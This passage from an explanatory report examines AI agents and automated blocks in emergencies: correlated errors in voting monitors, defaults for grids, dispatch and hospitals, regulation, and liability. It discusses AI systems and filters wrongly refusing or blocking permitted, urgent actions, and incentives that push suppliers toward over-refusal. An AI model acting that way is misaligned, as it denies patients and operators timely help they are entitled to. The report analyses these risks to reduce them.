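*sp* + 3((1 − *s*)*p*)².

With *p* at 1%, the vote performs as follows:

| Share of errors in common | Error rate of a two-out-of-three vote |
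|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 0.51% |
| 90% | 0.90% |

The error rate is four times that of independent detectors even when only 10% of errors are shared. At 90%, the second and third copies of the detector are almost useless.

Tests suggest copies share most of their errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), researchers asked small models to make rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 1 means they always move together. A model's answers to each question varied at random around a typical answer that was wrong, and asking again didn't correct that shared error.

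*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent answers *N* correlated ones are worth:

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation. At 0.906, 30 answers are worth about 1.1. That paper found correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from one model. It points out that voting can still work if the wrong answers are scattered, because the right one may get the most votes even without a majority. This doesn't help an agent that must decide whether to block an action, since there is only one wrong answer for the errors to land on.

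Using different models helps less than one might hope. In the estimation tests, the correlation between different models was still 0.591, so three of them are worth about 1.4 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

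It isn't clear whether buying from a second developer makes much difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the estimation tests found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. The paper also found that more accurate models had more similar errors. If so, replacing old models with better ones would reduce errors but make voting less useful against those that remain.

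Checking an agent with a different kind of system is more promising than checking it with copies of the same model. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of a learned component can share the same design faults, and recommends using different algorithms or sensors. In a hospital, a language model could read the order while ordinary software calculates the dose and a bed with built-in scales supplies the patient's weight. If the recorded weight were wrong, three models that relied on it would all approve the wrong dose. The scales would avoid that error because they weigh the patient directly, though they might introduce others.

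### A default for each setting

The following defaults are judgements based on the time budgets and the harm from each kind of error. Nobody has tested them as a set.

| Setting | Suggested default | Facts that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid protection | Relays with fixed rules and ride-through settings decide, with a two-out-of-three vote on the most important lines | The relays share parts or settings, or a single missed fault could destabilise the grid |
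| Grid control room | The agent takes one reversible step from an approved list, informs the operator and starts the default action in time for the deadline | Conditions change faster than the agent can measure the result, or the measurements disagree |
| Emergency calls | The agent sends help for a possible cardiac arrest, and the dispatcher confirms or recalls it | Few ambulances are free, or many of the calls are false |
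| Cardiac arrest in hospital | The agent prepares drugs and gives warnings but never blocks a standard treatment that staff request | The drug or dose is not part of the standard treatment |
| Ward prescribing | The agent holds a doubtful order and asks a pharmacist, with a deadline that suits the patient's condition | The patient is getting worse, nobody answers, or the dose could kill |

The default for emergency calls depends heavily on how many ambulances are free locally. If the agent sends 20 unnecessary ambulances an hour and dispatchers recall each one after three minutes, this uses 60 minutes of ambulance time every hour, the same as taking one ambulance out of service. A city with 50 free ambulances would lose only 2% of them, but a city with two would lose half, so its dispatchers should confirm each call before an ambulance leaves.

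## Who decides what happens when the system is unsure?

A city with two free ambulances needs a different default from a city with 50, and somebody has to choose it. The manufacturer, the AI supplier, the hospital or utility, the regulator, the person on the spot and the public can all influence the choice. They know different things, and most of them suffer more from one kind of error than the other.

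### What each party knows and risks

| Who | What they know | What they risk | Error they are likely to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | How the device fails | Lawsuits and recalls | False blocks, unless the device records them |
| AI supplier | How people misuse the model across all its customers | Blame for a catastrophe, or lost customers | False blocks on dangerous subjects |
| Hospital or utility | Its own patients, equipment and staffing | Lawsuits, bad inspections, damaged equipment | False blocks, if the harm falls on someone else |
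| Regulator | Incidents at many organisations | Blame for a disaster it could have prevented | False blocks |
| Person on the spot | The case in front of them | Their patient, their job, sometimes prosecution | Missed blocks if someone is visibly suffering, false blocks if they fear punishment |
| Public | Which harms matter most to them | Their lives, from either error | Whichever error has had less publicity |

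The last column is a judgement based on incentives, which can change. An AI supplier whose system refuses too often loses customers. Regulators can also discourage false blocks, as they do with ride-through rules meant to keep power plants from disconnecting too readily.

The public bears the harm from both errors but usually gets a say only afterwards. San Francisco's supervisors questioned Waymo ten weeks after the power cut. People could contribute earlier without understanding relays or drug libraries, because engineers have no special authority on some of the questions involved. One is whether people would accept a slightly longer average wait for an ambulance so that someone in cardiac arrest gets one sooner.

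### A pilot may break the rules

Under US aviation law, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and is the final authority on its operation (14 CFR 91.3, eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in Part 91, but only as far as the emergency requires. The Federal Aviation Administration can then ask for a written report.

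A pilot with smoke in the cabin can leave an assigned altitude without waiting for permission. This is like break-glass access, but without a mandatory review of every use.

eCFR's *In-flight emergency* gives the same power to the remote pilot of a drone, who is safe on the ground, so such broad trust doesn't seem to depend on pilots sharing the danger with their passengers. Regulators evidently thought that knowledge of the situation and clear responsibility were enough. Both rules give the authority to a person, so neither is a precedent for giving it to software.

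Legal authority also doesn't enable a person to release an interlock. A rule like this would not have helped the pilots at Warsaw, who needed the spoilers but had no way to make the aircraft's computers extend them.

### Grid operators must act

Grid operators in North America have a duty to act in an emergency. Under NERC's *Transmission Operations*, a reliability standard, each operator of a transmission grid "shall act" to keep its area reliable, either directly or by instructing others. Power plants and local network companies must follow those instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. A plant owner can therefore still protect a generator from damage, but anyone who can't comply with an instruction must tell the operator.

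The standard also requires the operator to default to the strictest limit when there are different limits for the same part of the grid.

Sometimes the only way to save a grid is to cut off some customers, which engineers call load shedding. On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and into Canada. The joint US-Canadian inquiry concluded that shedding enough load in time would have confined the blackout to northern Ohio. Operators may hesitate to shed load because the customers they cut off will complain and nobody will see the blackout they prevented.

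The inquiry recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they cut load according to approved guidelines. About three years later, a follow-up report published by the U.S. Department of Energy found the protection adequate but described it vaguely. Some state regulators had "informally expressed the view" that it was sufficient, and operators who followed the guidelines were "presumed" to have it. Operators with only minutes to decide need firmer protection because retaliation, as the report warned, can be a "powerful disincentive" to timely action.

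Operators also need the means to act. After the blackout, NERC required FirstEnergy, the utility at its centre, to be able to cut 1,500 MW of load in the Cleveland and Akron area within ten minutes of an order. The inquiry added that FirstEnergy should explain the plan to the communities it might cut off. This is a rare case of telling the public about a harmful default before anyone uses it.

### Hospitals that write their own pump limits

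English hospitals mostly build their own drug libraries for infusion pumps. HSSIB found that hospitals based these libraries on local guidance and policies, which were often outdated or left out differences between wards. A pump can therefore enforce an outdated policy.

Local knowledge can also make a library more dangerous. At the hospital trust where the three fentanyl overdoses happened, a pharmacist had set a single concentration for all three critical care units. During testing, two senior nurses pointed out that one unit used a different concentration, and the trust abandoned the single setting. Staff then had to enter the concentration before using the library, and in all three incidents the pump had the wrong one.

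The nurses were right that their unit worked differently, but the trust accommodated this by adding a step at which anyone could make a serious mistake. It could have changed the unit's practice instead. The pump's manufacturer had reportedly warned the trust about this risk, though nobody documented the warning. The manufacturer had also assumed that doctors prescribe drugs and nurses give them, and the trust didn't question this, but a doctor gave the dose in all three incidents.

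The trust later produced a library with a standard concentration, but network connection problems delayed the update to the pumps. So whoever sets a limit also needs to check which version each pump is using.

HSSIB recommended that specialists develop validated national libraries. These would save each hospital from repeating the same work, but a national limit could be wrong for a unit that treats unusually sick patients. A sensible compromise is a national library that hospitals can change, provided they record who approved each change, why, and when they will review it.

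### Software for urgent medical decisions

In the United States, the time a clinician has to check a recommendation helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software that made it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

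FDA reissued its interpretation in January 2026 as non-binding guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to a transcript by a regulatory consultancy, Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails this criterion because the professional probably won't have time for the review. These pairs of examples from the guidance show where FDA draws the line:

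| Subject | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates it as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Predicts the risk of future events | Predicts the risk in the next 24 hours |
| Back pain | Recommends care for chronic pain | Recommends care for acute pain after an injury |
| Risk of death | Estimates risk 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during an operation, to guide immediate action |

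Software that detects sepsis or a stroke and raises an alarm is also a device, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026). They explain that the agency used to consider urgency under a different criterion, which was about whether the software only supports a professional's decision. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington concludes that the overall approach to urgent decisions hasn't changed, and that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The examples suggest a broad meaning, since they include a risk over the next 24 hours, which may leave a doctor plenty of time to read the evidence.

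FDA's reasoning depends on *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It can lead them to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the software didn't prompt them. FDA expects this bias to grow in urgent situations, when people have less time to consider other information.

Short deadlines are a problem for any plan that relies on human approval. If a nurse has five seconds to approve an agent's request, they may catch an obvious mistake, such as the wrong patient, but can't check the agent's reasoning. Hospitals should measure how many errors nurses catch this way before counting their approval as a safeguard.

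The guidance mainly defines which software FDA oversees and leaves most choices about uncertainty to the developer. For exempt software, FDA recommends telling the professional about missing, corrupted or unexpected data. A sepsis alarm should likewise tell staff when it is silent because a blood test is missing, rather than because the patient is well.

### Europe's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them (European Commission, *Article 14*). Those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state" (wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

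In an emergency, the most important thing about a stop button is that it halts the AI system safely. For a system that adjusts a blood pressure drug, a safe halt could mean continuing to give the drug at a preset rate, as the FDA allows when a sensor comes loose. The developer has to design and test that fallback before anyone presses the button.

The right to disregard an output may not help much when a system wrongly blocks an action. A doctor can disregard an agent's refusal to release a drug, but the drug cabinet will still be locked. Developers of such equipment should give staff a control that releases the drug as well as one that stops the agent.

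These duties don't apply yet. Many of them were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include critical infrastructure, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The annex also lists systems that prioritise emergency calls or triage emergency patients.
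- **2 August 2028** for AI that is a safety component of a product under the EU laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product.

Hospitals and grid companies that buy AI before then can write the same requirements into their contracts.

### AI that controls physical equipment

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published joint advice titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers.

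The agencies' advice is voluntary, but they are firm that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." Because language models can invent plausible but false information, the agencies conclude that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control when no person is involved, since problems can escalate before anyone notices.

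On failure, the agencies recommend that operators:

- set performance and safety thresholds below which the system goes back to working without AI
- make sure that every AI-enabled process can revert to ordinary automation or manual control
- add the new ways in which AI can fail, and how to bypass or replace it, to their emergency plans
- train staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses, and to keep their manual skills.

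This is much better advice than shutting down, but ordinary automation and manual control are not interchangeable. Reverting to manual control is safe only if people can do the work in time. In Spain, staff switching reactors by hand could not.

Letting a language model in a grid control room connect a reactor by itself would also conflict with the advice, even though someone could reverse the step. An ordinary automatic controller can do that job faster and is easier to test. A language model could still help the operator interpret alarms or find the right procedure.

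CISA and its partners recognise that false alarms can cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators. They advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones. They also suggest contracts that give the operator control over when AI features are on, and ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to the supplier. These terms would protect a utility if its supplier had an outage or withdrew the model.

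### If a government blocks a model

US lawmakers have proposed three major bills on advanced AI that would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Refusing approval at that stage would not interrupt any services, because none would depend on the model yet.

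Blocking a model already in use could stop hospital triage software that depends on it, and staff might not learn of the block until the software stopped. A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, would require the government to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. A court hearing could give hospitals time to prepare, but an imminent risk would leave little time for a hearing.

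California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, addressed part of this problem. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly and to describe in advance the conditions for a shutdown. A developer shutting down a model would also have had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

This was a useful start, but "as appropriate" gave the developer a lot of discretion, and the clause didn't require developers to warn customers or provide a replacement service. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. The setting matters for shutdowns too, because an emergency department may depend on the same model that an office could do without.

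A better clause would distinguish between users. If the danger is that members of the public could use a model to make weapons, the government could cut off public access immediately and give identified hospitals a few weeks to switch. The FDA made a similar choice with the Impella heart pump controllers, which hospitals could keep using until the manufacturer serviced them. Hospitals shouldn't get the extra time if the model is dangerous in the hospital, for example because it recommends lethal doses, or if someone has stolen a hospital's access.

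### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense raises the question of whether a supplier may withhold a function in a crisis. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The Pentagon and Anthropic give different accounts of a conversation about missile defence. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that a Pentagon official had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to a defence official, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in effect that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to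 let the military use Claude for missile defence.

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and the time to intercept it is shorter. If the Pentagon's account is right, the phone call would be an escalation that could use up much of that time. If Anthropic's is right, no call would be necessary because the company had already given permission. Either way, the supplier and the customer should settle such a use in writing before a crisis. Even with permission, the model could refuse or a filter could block the request.

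The courts have reached different results on related designations:

- In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
- On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

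The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Neither ruling settles whether a supplier may restrict what customers do with its model. The appeals ruling concerns what the government may do about a supplier it doesn't trust, and the California ruling concerns the government's motive. The missile scenario was hypothetical, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic has ever withheld a function in an emergency.

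The government reasonably worries about depending on a company that could change a model during a war. But a supplier has good reasons to set limits, since it may know that its model is too unreliable for a particular weapon. A contract could accommodate both interests by listing the permitted uses and preventing either side from changing them during an emergency. The two sides would still have to agree on which uses to permit.

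### Deciding in advance or on the spot

People who decide in advance have time to consult experts and test a rule on past cases. Those who decide on the spot have less time and may be frightened or tired, but they know things that the rule's writers could not, such as a patient's unusual reaction to a drug.

Most of the precedents combine the two. A pilot normally follows the rules and may depart from them in an emergency. Whether such discretion reduces errors depends on how well people use it. Let *u* be the share of emergencies for which the rule is wrong, *r* the share of those in which staff recognise the problem and correct it, and *w* the share of the other emergencies in which they wrongly depart from a good rule. Discretion reduces errors if

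*ur* > (1 − *u*)*w*.

Suppose that a rule is wrong in 5% of emergencies and staff correct 80% of those errors. If wrongly overriding the rule does as much harm as wrongly following it, discretion helps only if staff override the rule in fewer than 4.2% of the emergencies where it is right. If wrongly following the rule does five times as much harm, the limit rises to 21%. If the harms are equal but the hospital improves the rule so that it is wrong in only 1% of emergencies, the limit falls to 0.8%. These numbers are invented, but a hospital could estimate its own by reviewing past overrides and the cases in which staff should have overridden a rule but didn't.

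Better rules reduce the need for discretion, but someone still has to handle the cases nobody foresaw. That person should know beforehand that the decision is theirs. At Daegu, the driver of train 1080 tried to reach superiors while passengers sat beside a burning train. A written rule giving drivers the authority to evacuate might have saved that time.

The case for deciding in advance is stronger for an AI agent, because its judgement is least tested in emergencies that nobody foresaw. But advance decisions go out of date, as HSSIB found with hospitals' policies, so each default needs a named owner and a review date.

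### Who answers for a harmful block?

Courts have punished people after disasters that involved blocks and overrides, including the two train drivers at Daegu and the nurse at Vanderbilt. It is much harder to hold anyone responsible for a block that only delayed treatment, partly because of how the law treats causation.

Two English cases show the difficulty. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a hospital doctor declined to see a man who turned out to have arsenic poisoning, and the man died. The court found the doctor negligent but did not hold the hospital liable, because the man would probably have died even with prompt treatment. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay in referring a patient with cancer reduced the patient's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The patient lost the case because long-term survival had been unlikely even without the delay.

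If a faulty block did the same to 100 patients, about 17 more would die, but under this rule perhaps none of the families would receive compensation. Some US states do allow claims for a lost chance of survival.

Uneven liability changes which default a company will choose. In the drug cabinet example, the harm was 100 units from a missed drug and 40 from a wrong release, which put the threshold for refusing at 71%. Now suppose that the company pays for all the harm from wrong releases but only a tenth of the harm from refusals. The threshold that minimises the company's own losses is

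10 ÷ (10 + 40) = 20%.

The company would then refuse a request with a 30% chance of being wrong, even though refusing would do almost six times as much expected harm as releasing the drug.

The SAFE AI Act, one of the three proposals in Congress, could give developers another reason to block. It would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but courts might decide that a refusal or an outage is not an action. The grid standard offers an alternative, because an operator can breach it by failing to act.

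Responsibility for a harmful block should depend on who could have prevented it:

- **The manufacturer** should answer for a faulty sensor or a fallback mode that doesn't do what it promised.
- **The AI supplier** should answer for a filter that blocks uses it agreed to support, or for withdrawing a model without the notice it promised.
- **The hospital or utility** should answer for the limits it set, for having too few people to answer requests, and for having no backup.
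- **The regulator** should explain publicly why it required a block, and correct the rule if the block does more harm than it prevents.
- **The person on the spot** should answer for recklessness, but not for following an approved emergency procedure or for a block that they had no means of releasing.

Several parties may share the blame for one incident. CISA and its partners recommend setting out everyone's responsibilities beforehand to avoid confusion about liability. Contracts should also require each party to keep its logs and share them after an incident, since an injured patient can't prove that a block caused harm if the supplier has the only record of it.
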